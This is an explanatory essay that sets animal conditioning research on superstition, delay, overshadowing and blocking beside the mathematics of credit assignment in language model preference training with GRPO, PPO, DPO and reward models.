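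Skinner thought that each bird had happened to be doing something when the food came, and that the food made it do that thing more often. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing when the next food came, which strengthened the habit again. One bird got food only once a minute, and over many hours its sharp head movement turned into a hop from side to side. When Skinner stopped feeding it, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped. After he had let the hop die out a second time and resumed the timed feeding, the bird began to walk about the cage instead and never returned to hopping.

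If Skinner was right, almost any behaviour could absorb the credit by coincidence. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Four pigeons got free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged 8 seconds. The birds settled into two kinds of behaviour. Soon after eating, they turned in circles, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. As the next feeding approached, they switched to another behaviour, nearly always pecking at the wall around the feeder, and continued until the food came.

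Turning and flapping rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward is a poor explanation for them. Some of Skinner's rituals may have been of this kind, although his hopping bird hopped right up to the moment of feeding. Pecking is an even greater problem for his theory. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. If Skinner were right, they would have done it more and more, but they abruptly stopped and began to peck the wall. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it had not pecked in any earlier session.

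Pigeons naturally peck at food, and Staddon and Simmelhag found that in most cases the birds had transferred this response to the time when they expected food. They did not think this principle explained everything. One bird kept its head in the feeder opening for 26 sessions of irregular feeding and began to peck only after it was moved to the regular schedule. In another laboratory, pigeons learned to peck a lit key when their reward was a reduction in electric shock, which doesn't normally make a pigeon peck. *The "Superstition" Experiment* therefore proposes more generally that the animal's species, motivation and situation determine which behaviours it tries, and that reward then selects among them.

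Staddon and Simmelhag also cite an experiment by Williams and Williams (1969) in which a light came on shortly before food, but pecking the light turned it off and cancelled the food. The pigeons kept pecking, a behaviour that had come to accompany food, even though it lost them meals.

Policy-gradient training should not reproduce this last result. If the policy generates fresh responses and an action lowers their scores, the expected update makes that action less probable. Skinner's schedule also has little effect on a method with a good baseline. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Without a baseline, a constant positive score would make each sampled response slightly more probable. The expected update would still be zero, but the policy could drift by chance towards one option and stay near it for a long time,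 because updates become very small once a choice is nearly certain. Random scores cause updates even under GRPO, since some responses score above the group average by chance, and researchers have trained language models on random rewards to see the effects of such updates.

*The "Superstition" Experiment* suggests which behaviours are likely to receive mistaken credit. The pigeons ended up repeating something they were already disposed to do around food, not an arbitrary movement. A language model also starts preference fine-tuning with strong habits, acquired from its training text and from imitating example answers. A compliment that the model already writes fairly often is therefore likely to absorb credit. Extending the pigeon result to language models is an inference, but it agrees with the mathematics, in which a score can directly strengthen only sampled responses.

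### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

Temporal-difference learning is a method from reinforcement learning that handles delay by learning from changes in a prediction, without waiting for the final reward. At each moment t, the learner has a prediction V_t of the reward still to come. When the next moment arrives, it computes a prediction error:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V_{t+1} − V_t

Here r_t is any reward received at that step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. The learner then adds α · δ_t to V_t, where the learning rate α determines how much each error changes the prediction.

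Suppose a tone comes first, then a pause, then a click, and then food worth 1. All predictions start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. On the first trial, only the food is a surprise, so the prediction at the click rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the click raises the predicted reward from 0 to 0.5, so the prediction at the pause rises to 0.25. On the third trial, the prediction at the tone rises to 0.125. Credit moves back one step per trial, so no single step has to span the whole delay. PPO's critic serves the same purpose, and PPO computes its advantages from prediction errors of this kind.

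Many neuroscientists believe that the brain works in a similar way and dopamine, a chemical that some nerve cells use to signal to others, carries the prediction error. If so, unexpected food should trigger dopamine release. After training, the release should come at the tone instead, because the tone is now the surprise, and dopamine should fall if the food doesn't arrive. Food that the animal fully expects produces no error, which is why experiments on blocked cues are an important test of the theory.

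Moving credit back one step at a time is slow. An eligibility trace speeds this up by keeping a fading record of recent moments, so that a single error can update the predictions at all of them. If the trace keeps 90 per cent of its strength per step, the first food in the example raises the predictions at the click, the pause and the tone by 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. In PPO, the setting λ determines how quickly such a trace fades.

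Connections between nerve cells, called synapses, seem to have traces of this kind. Yagishita and colleagues (2014) activated individual synapses in brain tissue from mice and released dopamine at various times afterwards. The dopamine strengthened a synapse only if it arrived within about two seconds. A trace this short could help explain why Grice's rats struggled with delays of a few seconds. It is too short to cover the 30-second delay in Lattal and Gleeson's experiments, so those animals must also have relied on something else, such as intermediate predictions or a longer-lasting memory.

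*Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* studied rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region where dopamine is released during reward learning. These rats learned to press a lever for immediate food as well as healthy rats did, and pressed slightly more, but they learned less well when the food was delayed. The core therefore helps to bridge a delay, but the result doesn't show whether it stores a trace or does something else, such as predicting the food.

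Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain above the eyes, causes a different error. Walton and colleagues (2010) had monkeys choose repeatedly among options whose chances of reward changed over time. Monkeys with this damage still learned from rewards, but they credited each reward to other choices made around the same time as well as to the choice that earned it. For example, if a monkey chose option A many times and then earned a reward with option B, that reward could make the monkey more likely to return to A.

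Giving all tokens equal credit resembles this spread, but whether it does lasting harm depends on how the choices are related. If neighbouring choices are independent, A gets undeserved credit from some rewards and undeserved blame from some failures, and these cancel over time. But the monkeys' choices came in long runs, so A was regularly nearby when B was rewarded. Similarly, in a fixed set of preference pairs, a friendly opening that usually comes with a correct answer gets undeserved credit when that answer is rewarded.

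### Learning with longer gaps between rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, challenge the temporal-difference account of dopamine. They gave thirsty mice a quarter-second tone followed about one second later by sugar water, and judged that a mouse had learned when it began to lick at the tone. The delay between tone and reward was the same for all the mice, but the gap between trials was 60 seconds for one group and 600 seconds for another.

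The mice with 60-second gaps needed an average of 94 trials to learn, and those with 600-second gaps needed 8.8. Both groups took roughly an hour and a half of training, spread over several days, with no measurable difference between them. Mice with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds followed the same pattern, needing 176 and 16.7 trials. Dopamine release at the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials when the gaps were ten times as long.

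The proportional rule did not hold with gaps of an hour. It implied that mice should learn in 1.3 trials, but they took 3.6. A *Publisher Correction* by Burke, Taylor and colleagues (August 2026) realigned a plot of licking by one example mouse in this one-hour group but did not change these numbers.

The researchers tested several simpler explanations. Mice with long gaps had fewer trials per day, so they might have been thirstier or found each trial more novel. But another group with 60-second gaps and only six trials a day learned no faster per trial than the original 60-second group. Staying in the apparatus for 55 minutes after those six trials did not significantly speed up learning either. Extra tones without reward during the long gaps did not slow learning.

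In another group, only half of the tones led to sugar water, which doubled the time between rewards but not the time between tones. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards instead of 94, so the time between rewards, not between tones, seems to determine how many rewards mice need to learn. However, two of the ten mice never began to lick at the tone, and by the end of training the others licked less than half as much as mice rewarded after every tone.

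Burke and colleagues explain the rule with a retrospective model, in which learning happens when a reward arrives and the animal looks back for what came before it. The model first estimates how often a tone preceded the reward, written p(tone | reward). It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the tone:

p(reward | tone) = p(tone | reward) · p(reward) / p(tone)

If a tone preceded every reward, but tones were twice as common as rewards, the result is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Both parts of this calculation should cover the same period of past experience, say one hour. The model continuously updates its estimates of how common tones and rewards are, but it can update p(tone | reward) only when a reward arrives. It makes 60 of these updates in an hour if rewards come every minute, but only six if they come every ten minutes, so each of the six must count for ten times as much.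 The amount learned per reward is therefore proportional to the time between rewards.

Prediction-error theory can account for much of this if its learning rate grows with the time between rewards. Burke and colleagues tested this change, and the altered model roughly fitted the mice's behaviour. On a statistical measure of fit, it had about one-sixteenth as much support as the retrospective model. It still needed somewhat more total training time when trials were further apart, and it did not reproduce how strongly dopamine responded to the tone after learning. Burke and colleagues also object that the change is ad hoc, since a temporal-difference learner updates its predictions at every moment and there is no particular reason for its learning rate to depend on the time between rewards.

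Defenders of prediction-error learning could also argue that a mouse replays earlier trials in its brain during a long gap and so gets extra practice. If it replayed all tones equally, the additional unrewarded tones should have displaced useful replays and impaired learning, but they didn't. If it mainly replayed rewarded trials, this would be close to retrospective learning, as Burke and colleagues acknowledge.

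The timing of the dopamine signals is another problem for the standard theory. In mice that got a reward after half of the tones, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but did not begin to fall when a reward was missing until about 107. Under the theory, both responses should begin at the same time. The researchers accept that a version of the theory in which animals learn the timing of the reward later could explain the gap.

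Prediction-error theorists have made adjustments of this kind before. Dopamine sometimes climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward, which seems odd for an error signal, because a rise the animal can predict should not be an error. Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* that some theorists attribute the climb to uncertainty that the animal's senses keep correcting, and others to lapses of memory. In their own experiments with tones, they found the climb only when the gap between trials averaged 8 seconds rather than 55 and the tone's pitch changed as the reward approached. They had predicted this from the retrospective model by assuming that memory traces are shorter when events are frequent. Both papers come largely from the laboratory that developed the model, so tests by other groups would be especially useful.

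The step with Bayes' rule also applies to spurious features, whichever theory is right about mice. Suppose 90 per cent of high-scoring answers open with a compliment. If 90 per cent of all answers do too, this is no evidence that compliments raise scores, because the chance of a high score is the same with and without one. GRPO makes a similar correction when it subtracts the group's average score. Compliments in low-scoring answers then get negative updates, which offset the positive ones in high-scoring answers.

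### Which effects of delay carry over to language models

The time between rewards has no counterpart in ordinary preference fine-tuning. An update depends on the responses in the batch and on the trainer's settings, so pausing training for ten minutes between batches would not change it.

Delay within a response doesn't weaken the update either, as long as the trainer doesn't discount later rewards. GRPO and DPO give every token in a response the same weight, so credit doesn't fall with delay as learning did in Grice's rats. In PPO with λ below 1, the direct weight of the final reward does fade exponentially towards the start of the response, but the critic's predictions make up for this, much as the click and the pause did in the example with the tone.

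Interference from intervening events does carry over. Each additional choice made after a useful token and before the score adds noise to the update, as in the example with 500 irrelevant choices. In this respect, language model training is closer to Revusky's account than to one based on elapsed time. The rough equivalent of his home cage is a long stretch of nearly forced text, which interferes little because a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 adds only about 4 per cent as much noise as an even choice.

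The parallel is weaker for the effects of more experience. In Revusky's account, the rat forms associations with events during the delay, and these compete with the correct association. In a policy gradient, irrelevant choices add only noise, which more samples remove. A closer counterpart to Revusky's competing events is a feature that repeatedly appears alongside good answers in a fixed set of preference pairs. Whether that feature absorbs the credit depends on how it competes with the causal feature.

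## Animal experiments on cues that compete for credit

Pavlov's laboratory trained dogs by always presenting a strong and a weak stimulus together before a reinforcer. The dogs later did not respond to the weak stimulus alone, although they could learn to respond to it when it was trained without the strong one. Psychologists call this effect overshadowing.

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, points out that some of these dogs had already learned about the strong stimulus in earlier experiments. He therefore repeated the test with rats that had no such history. The rats pressed a bar for food, and four times a day a three-minute cue came on and ended with a half-second electric shock, whatever the rat was doing. A rat that expects a shock presses less. Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three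 minutes before it. This suppression ratio is 0.50 if the rat ignores the cue and 0 if it stops pressing, so a low ratio means the rat has learned to fear the cue.

After 16 trials with a light and an 80-decibel noise together, the rats had learned about both. The median ratio was 0.05 for the light alone and 0.25 for the noise alone. Kamin gave other rats eight trials with the noise lowered to 50 decibels. Their ratios were 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise, so the light had almost completely overshadowed the quiet noise. When these rats later heard the quiet noise alone before each shock, they learned no faster than rats that had never heard it.

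The difference in intensity was not enough on its own to cause overshadowing. When Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes, rats trained with the light and the quiet noise came to fear both. A strong shock makes rats learn about any cue within a few trials, so they no longer learned about the light much sooner than the noise. Kamin concluded that overshadowing occurs when an animal learns about one cue well before the other. Theodor (1965), in a thesis based on Kamin's method, also found overshadowing only when animals learned about one cue much more slowly than the other. Mackintosh (1976) again found that overshadowing depended on the intensity of the cues.

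For a language model, the nearest equivalent of intensity is extractability, which is how easily the model can detect a feature from the representations it already has. An exclamation mark is easy to detect, while recognizing a correct storage time for eggs requires knowledge. If models behave like Kamin's rats, the exclamation mark should have an early advantage in competing for credit.

### Blocking and unblocking

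Kamin next trained rats on one cue before adding the other, to give the first cue a head start. He used the 80-decibel noise and the light, which rats learn about at similar speeds. Each group had 8 to 20 rats, and at the end all of them saw the light alone.

| First stage | Second stage | Median ratio for the light |
|---|---|---|
| None | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise, 16 trials | Noise and light, 8 trials | 0.45 |
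| Noise, 24 trials | None | 0.44 |
| Noise and light, 8 trials | Noise, 16 trials | 0.25 |

The rats in the top two rows saw the light before a shock equally often, but only those without earlier noise training feared it. The noise training had blocked learning about the light. The rats in the third row had never seen the light before the test, and they reacted to it about as little as the blocked rats did. The order of training mattered, because the same noise trials reduced fear of the light much less in the last group, where they came after the trials with the light. Kamin attributed that group's weaker fear to the four days between its last trial with the light and the test.

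Light also blocked noise when Kamin reversed their roles. Extra trials with both cues did not weaken the effect, but shorter training on the noise produced only partial blocking. When Kamin first presented the noise without shocks until the fear of it died out (extinction), the noise no longer blocked the light.

The rats did notice the light, which ruled out Kamin's original guess that they were too occupied with the noise. Of 153 rats that had already had 16 noise trials, 106 pressed relatively more when the light first came on with the noise, and only 17 pressed less. The rats could also use the light when it carried new information. In one experiment, the noise and light came on together and no shock followed. After one such trial the median ratio had risen to 0.31, while it stayed at 0.02 in rats that heard the noise alone without a shock.

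Kamin then made the shock surprising by training rats on the noise with a 1-milliampere shock and raising it to 4 milliamperes when he added the light. Their ratio for the light was 0.14, so most of the blocking had disappeared, an effect called unblocking. Rats that got 4 milliamperes throughout had a ratio of 0.36, not significantly different from the 0.45 of the blocked group, so the change in the shock mattered more than its severity.

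An unexpected second shock, five seconds after the usual one, also helped rats learn about the light. Rats that got the double shock from the start learned no faster than usual, so the second shock did not help simply by making the training more severe. Kamin proposed that an animal learns about a cue only when the event that follows surprises it.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner expressed this idea as an equation. After each trial, every cue that was present changes its strength by

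ΔV_i = α_i · β · (λ − ΣV)

V_i is the strength of cue i, or how strongly it predicts the reinforcer. The salience α_i is higher for more noticeable cues, β is a learning rate that depends on the reinforcer, and λ is the total strength that the reinforcer can support. ΣV is the combined strength of all cues present. The term in brackets is the shared prediction error, the gap between the outcome and the combined prediction. If each cue had its own error, λ − V_i, every cue's strength would eventually reach λ and the cues would not compete.

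Overshadowing follows from unequal saliences. Let λ and β be 1, and suppose a light with salience 0.4 and a noise with salience 0.1 both start with zero strength. On the first trial the error is 1, so the light gains 0.4 and the noise 0.1. The error is now 0.5, so on the second trial they gain 0.2 and 0.05. The light gains four times as much as the noise on each trial, and learning stops when their strengths add up to 1, at 0.8 for the light and 0.2 for the noise. The noise would have reached 1 if trained alone, but more slowly. The light only starts to reduce the noise's gain on the second trial, because the error on the first is 1 whether or not the light is present.

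For blocking, suppose the noise already has a strength of 0.9 when the light is added, and the two are equally salient. The remaining error of 0.1 splits equally between them, so the light ends at 0.05 and the noise at 0.95. In a control group that starts with both cues at zero, each ends at 0.5. In unblocking, a stronger shock raises λ from 1 to 2 when the light is added, so the error is 1.1 and the light ends at 0.55.

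The absence of overshadowing with a 4-milliampere shock is harder to explain, because the rule gives the weaker cue the same fraction of λ however strong the shock is. But a fifth of a large λ might be enough to stop a rat from pressing the lever, and the two cues would then look equally strong in Kamin's test.

The rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even while the reinforcer keeps coming. Suppose an animal learns about two cues separately until each has a strength of 1. When the cues are presented together, they predict 2, but the reinforcer supports only 1, so the error is −1 and both cues lose strength. *Reasoning Rats* (Beckers, Miller and colleagues, 2006) cites a 1978 experiment in which animals' responses declined in this way.

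The equation treats causal and spurious cues the same way. The cue that gains strength first leaves less strength for the others to gain, so a spurious cue can block a causal one. Suppose a reward model has learned to give long answers high scores. If the better answer in a training pair is also the longer one, the pair produces little error, and the model learns little from it about accuracy. This inference holds only if reward models share their errors among features as the equation does, which is plausible because the Bradley-Terry formula compares only total scores.

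### Relative validity

Kamin's blocked rats had learned about one cue before the other appeared. Wagner, Logan, Haberlandt and Price (1968) showed that cues also compete when all of them are present from the start. On every trial, a light came on with one of two tones, and a reinforcer followed on half the trials. In one group, the reinforcer always followed one tone and never the other. In another group, it followed each tone half the time. The light predicted the reinforcer equally well in both groups, but animals responded to it less in the first group, where the tones were better predictors.

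The Rescorla-Wagner rule explains this only with an additional assumption. If all three cues have equal salience and start at zero, and λ is 1, the informative tones end at 2/3 and −1/3 and the light at 1/3. (A negative strength means that the cue predicts the absence of the reinforcer.) The strengths then add up to 1 on trials with the reinforcer and 0 on trials without it. With uninformative tones, the light also ends at 1/3 on average if both kinds of trial change the strengths at the same rate. If trials with the reinforcer change them twice as fast, the light ends at 4/9 with uninformative tones but still at 1/3 with informative ones. Modellers often assume such a difference in rate, but the calculation shows that a shared error alone does not produce every kind of competition.

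The experiment implies that counting how often compliments occur in preferred and rejected answers isn't enough to predict how much credit a model will give them, because the credit also depends on how well the other features in the same answers predict the labels.

### Taste, light and noise as causes of illness

A cue's salience depends on the outcome it is paired with, which makes salience harder to use for predictions. Rats readily associate tastes with illness, and sights and sounds with shocks. Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats sweet water while a light and a noise accompanied the drinking. Some rats then received a shock, and others became ill after exposure to X-rays. As Garcia (1981) recounts, the shocked rats later avoided only the bright, noisy water, and the ill rats avoided only the sweet water. Garcia and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets, using their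 size and taste as the cues. Shock made the rats avoid the size, and illness made them avoid the taste.

The light and noise can't simply have been more noticeable than the taste, because the taste got the credit when the rats became ill. The Rescorla-Wagner rule can describe this result only if salience is set separately for each combination of cue and reinforcer. Rats apparently start with a bias about which kinds of things cause which kinds of harm, and this bias determines which cue gets the credit.

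*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later review, criticises the original experiment for lacking important controls. One possible concern is that illness makes a rat wary of tastes in general, regardless of what it tasted before becoming ill. According to the review, later experiments addressed the missing controls.

The parallel with language models is limited because every reward in preference fine-tuning is a number or a label. Nothing about a score of 0.8 links it to accuracy rather than friendliness in the way that nausea is linked to taste. A comparable bias could come only from the prompt and from what the model has already learned. For example, if the model already represents "helpful answer" and "friendly answer" similarly, an update intended to strengthen one may also strengthen the other.

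### Dopamine and blocked cues

A blocked cue and a control cue precede a reward equally often. Dopamine neurons should therefore respond to both if they only track which cues accompany rewards, but mainly to the control cue if they carry the prediction error.

Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001) tested how cues compete for credit in monkeys. They first showed the monkeys one picture that was followed by juice and another that was not. They then added a new picture to each, and juice followed both pairs. The new picture added to the first was redundant because the first already predicted juice, while the other new picture was informative. When the monkeys saw the new pictures alone, they licked in anticipation mainly at the informative one, and their dopamine neurons responded mainly to it too. Juice after the redundant picture activated the neurons, as an unexpected reward should. When no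 juice followed the informative picture, their activity fell.

These recordings show that dopamine follows the prediction error, but not that it causes learning. To test whether it does, Steinberg and colleagues (2013) created an error artificially in rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate with light. The rats learned that one cue predicted sugar water, and then the researchers added a second cue. Normally the first cue would have blocked learning about the second, because the rats already expected the sugar water. But when the researchers activated the neurons just as the sugar water arrived, the rats later responded more to the second cue than rats that had received the activation at other times.

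A burst of dopamine was thus enough to give credit to a redundant cue. The burst may have acted as a false error signal, or it may have made the sugar water seem better than usual, which would resemble Kamin's stronger shock. Either explanation fits the idea that an animal learns about an added cue when the outcome exceeds what all the cues together predicted.

### Failures to replicate blocking

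In 2016, Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rats and mice, some using shocks and some using food, and none produced a significant blocking effect. Textbooks had treated blocking as a firm result for decades. Maes and colleagues suspected that journals had published the successful experiments while the failures went unpublished.

*Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (Seraganian, 2022) defends the original blocking finding and builds on an earlier reply by Soto (2018). The experimental animals learned about cue A and then about A and X together, while the control animals learned about a different cue, B, before the same training with A and X. In three experiments, the control animals had hardly learned about X, so there was nothing to block. Seraganian attributes this to overshadowing in two of them, where the control groups' suppression ratios were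 0.50 and about 0.56. In another experiment, both groups showed almost complete fear of X, with ratios of 0.02, which Seraganian explains by a tone so salient that it overshadowed the light.

Soto's other main objection is that A and X were both sounds in ten experiments. An animal that has learned about one sound may respond to a similar one, which would hide any blocking. Maes and colleagues replied that such generalisation is limited when one sound is familiar and the other new, and that their results remained negative when they left out the three experiments with poor learning in the control group. Seraganian concedes that pigeons have shown blocking between two visual cues, so using the same sense does not always prevent it.

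Seraganian also objects that Maes and colleagues averaged up to ten test presentations of X without a reinforcer, while Kamin used only the first. Fear fades during such a test, so differences between groups shrink. Maes and colleagues put the results of individual trials online, so this objection is easy to check, but Seraganian does not report having done so.

These replies plausibly explain many of the failures, but they came after the results were known. Other laboratories have found blocking in many species, so the failures are better evidence that blocking depends on conditions researchers don't fully understand than that it doesn't exist.

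One such condition is the amount of training with the first cue. Sanderson, Jones and Austen (2016), in *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking*, taught mice that a light came before a sugar pellet, and then added a noise. The light blocked the noise after 200 trials but not after 80, even though the mice's response to the light had levelled off by 80 trials. When the mice were trained with the noise first, 80 trials were enough for it to block the light. The mice apparently kept learning about the light after their behaviour stopped changing, so their behaviour was a poor guide to how much they had learned.

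Competition also weakens when trials follow each other quickly. Kang, Reverte and colleagues (2021), in *Agency rescues competition for credit assignment among predictive cues*, gave 16 rats ten-second cues with gaps that averaged only about ten seconds. Half of the rats could start each trial by poking their noses into a hole. Each of the others received the same sequence of cues and sugar water as a partner in the first group. Blocking appeared only in the rats that started their own trials.

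Kang and colleagues found the same difference in a task where competition between cues should make rats prefer the one rewarded less often. Sugar water followed cue X on 75 per cent of its trials, but only when another reliable cue was also present. It followed cue Y on only 25 per cent, but the unrewarded trials included a cue that already predicted no reward. By the end of training, the rats with control responded more to Y than to X. The passive rats did not, and they slightly preferred X in one block of sessions.

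A policy trained with PPO or GRPO also generates its own trials, but this is no reason to expect stronger competition among features, because the update equations contain no term for whether the policy controls the next trial.

### Attention and causal reasoning

Psychologists disagree about why cues compete. Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn to ignore a cue that predicts the outcome no better than the other cues present. Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed that a cue loses its ability to enter into new learning once the event after it is no longer surprising, which would explain both blocking and why all conditioning eventually levels off. Both theories attribute the competition to how the animal processes the cue, while the Rescorla-Wagner rule attributes it to the prediction error.

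Azorlosa and Cicala (1986) explain in *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials* that the number of trials on which the two cues appear together can distinguish between these accounts. An animal must experience the added cue as redundant at least once before it can learn to ignore it, so blocking after a single trial with both cues would support the error account.

Kamin's data are ambiguous on this point. Rats that had received the light and noise together eight times later learned about the light somewhat faster than rats new to it, but so did rats that had received the pair only once. All the measurable learning about the light had therefore happened on the first trial. This fits the attention theories, but the Rescorla-Wagner rule also implies that most of a small gain comes early.

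Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015) obtained a clearer result with crickets in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*. They trained crickets to associate a visual pattern with water, then presented the pattern and an odour together before water once. These crickets learned nothing measurable about the odour, whereas crickets that had not first learned to associate the pattern with water did learn about it. The pattern-trained crickets still moved their mouthparts in response to the odour, which suggests that they had noticed it.

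Terao and colleagues also ran an experiment without a competing cue. They gave crickets a drug that blocks the action of octopamine, a chemical that helps insects learn from rewards, and paired an odour with water four times. The next day, without the drug, one more pairing produced no learning. Crickets that had received the odour and water separately under the drug learned normally from one pairing. Terao and colleagues had predicted this from a model in which the drug prevents the learned response but still lets the odour come to predict water, leaving no prediction error the next day. Theories that depend on competition between cues do not explain the result. It is strong evidence for prediction errors in crickets, but it doesn't rule out a role for attention in mammals.

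Beckers and colleagues argue that blocking in rats may involve something like causal reasoning. If a noise causes a shock, and adding a light makes the shock no stronger, one can infer that the light is not a cause. This inference holds only if two causes together would have a greater effect than one, and if the shock is weak enough to increase.

Each of the three experiments used 72 rats. Some rats first learned that two unrelated cues were followed by the same shock whether they appeared separately or together, which suggests that the effects of cues do not add together. These rats later showed no blocking with new cues, while rats that had received as many shocks without this training did. In a further experiment, blocking occurred when the training shock was weaker than another shock the rats had experienced, but not when it was the strongest they had experienced. The Rescorla-Wagner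 rule predicts the opposite, with stronger shocks producing more blocking.

The remaining experiment supported the theory less, because teaching rats that effects add up did not reliably strengthen blocking. Beckers and colleagues suggest that rats may assume by default that effects add up. They also accept that simpler associative learning probably contributes to blocking, since blocking can occur where the causal inference would not be valid.

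### Hidden credit

Ralph Miller and colleagues developed the comparator hypothesis, in which an animal learns about each cue that accompanies the reinforcer, and the cues don't compete during learning. When the animal later encounters one of these cues, it compares how well that cue and the cues that accompanied it in training predict the reinforcer. It responds weakly if one of the others is the better predictor. The hypothesis implies that an overshadowed cue received more credit during learning than the animal's behaviour shows.

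To test this, an experimenter can extinguish the companion after training and then present the overshadowed cue again. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the overshadowed cue should stay weak, because the rule changes the strength only of cues that are present. Denniston, Savastano and colleagues (2003) found that responses to the overshadowed cue recovered. The recovery also affected later learning, as the cue could block learning about a new one only after they had extinguished its companion.

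Other experiments contradict this. When Kamin extinguished fear of the noise after training with both cues, the light remained blocked. Holland (1999) also found no recovery after extinguishing overshadowing or blocking cues, and concluded that the animals had failed to learn about the weaker cue. Recovery therefore seems to occur only under some conditions, and both explanations may be partly right.

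The distinction matters when removing a spurious feature from a language model. If credit can be hidden, a test on long answers may miss the model's preference for compliments, which may then appear once length no longer dominates the score.

A suppressed cue can also gain strength under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which stores no hidden association for it. If an experimenter extinguishes the stronger of the two cues that ended at 0.8 and 0.2, then trains both together again, they split the remaining error of 0.8 four to one. The stronger cue ends at 0.64 and the weaker one at 0.36. If the experimenter instead trains only the weaker cue after the extinction, it rises to 1. By analogy, a trainer who removes a preference for length and then trains on the same kind of comparisons may find that compliments have gained some of the credit that length had.

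## When preference training gives a spurious feature weight: the mathematical results

Preference losses contain a counterpart to the shared prediction error of the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Suppose a reward model describes each response by a list of features φ, such as accuracy and length, and adds them up with weights θ to get the score. For a training pair, Δφ is the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's, and the margin is the preferred response's lead in score, θ · Δφ. One gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the weight of feature i by

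Δθ_i = η · (1 − σ(margin)) · Δφ_i

Here η is the learning rate and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), so 1 − σ(margin) is the probability the model gave to the option the rater rejected. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives the same update for DPO, with β as an extra multiplier and a margin computed from the implicit rewards.

The term 1 − σ(margin) has no index i, so it multiplies every feature difference in the pair. It is 0.5 when the margin is 0, 0.12 when the margin is 2 and 0.018 when the margin is 4. If a reward model already scores longer answers four points higher, and the more accurate answer in a new pair is also longer, the weight on accuracy grows by only about one twenty-eighth as much as it would if length had no weight. If the more accurate answer is shorter, the margin is −4, the factor is 0.98, and the weight on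 accuracy grows nearly twice as much as it would if length had no weight. The model therefore learns the most from pairs in which length and accuracy favor different answers, much as Kamin's rats started learning again when the shock was unexpectedly strong.

The match with Rescorla-Wagner is closest when margins are small, because 1 − σ(margin) is then approximately (2 − margin) / 4. The numerator is the Rescorla-Wagner error for an outcome worth two points. Moya and colleagues use this approximation and put its error below 0.02 for margins of up to one point and below 0.12 for margins of up to two. Reading the approximation as the Rescorla-Wagner rule is an inference from the algebra.

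The two rules differ when margins are large. The factor 1 − σ(margin) is always positive, so a feature that always favours the preferred response keeps gaining weight, though more and more slowly. Two features learned separately also don't lose weight when they first appear together in a preferred response, whereas two conditioned cues can. A feature loses weight only on pairs where it favours the rejected response.

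Salience also has a counterpart, the size of Δφ_i, which is the difference between the two answers on feature i. The feature contributes θ_i · Δφ_i to the margin, and each step changes this contribution in proportion to the square of Δφ_i. If the model's representation separates two answers by two units of length and one unit of accuracy, length's contribution grows four times as much as accuracy's.

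In a real reward model, the features are the numbers in the network's last layer, and training changes the network that computes them as well as their weights. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update to the final scoring layer equals the prediction error times the distance between the two responses' representations. For the rest of the network, the paper proves only an upper bound on the update's size, under a smoothness assumption.

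Xie and colleagues then compared pairs on which a reward model was equally wrong, and found larger gradients for pairs whose responses were further apart. In RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, the reasoning pairs were closest together and produced the weakest gradients. One such pair is a correct program and a nearly identical one with a logical error. When they divided each pair's update by its distance, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by more than 5 per cent in the best cases. Their result is about some pairs having more influence on training than others, but the equation for the scoring layer also applies within a pair, so a feature that spreads responses far apart should gain weight faster than a subtle one.

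### Where the competition takes place

In a reward model, all features of a response compete for weight. Lambert notes that the score usually comes from a single representation of the whole text, often the one at its end-of-text token. A compliment in the first line and a correct number in the last line therefore add to the same margin.

DPO's margin is the difference between two sums of implicit token rewards, so tokens compete for credit, as features do. All tokens in a response share a weight that shrinks as the margin grows, whichever tokens made it grow. If the model can widen the margin just by making "Good question!" more probable, the remaining tokens get smaller updates the next time it trains on the pair. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO's gradients concentrate on the early tokens when the text so far largely determines how it will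 continue. The paper uses this to explain why safety training can change little more than the opening words of a refusal.

In DPO, the margin measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model, so it starts at zero for every pair, even if the reference model already strongly prefers long answers. A habit from pretraining therefore can't block learning the way the noise blocked the light. Running DPO again with the tuned model as the new reference returns the margin to zero and the factor to 0.5, so a feature that had almost stopped gaining weight in the first round can start gaining it again. Both points are inferences from the formula.

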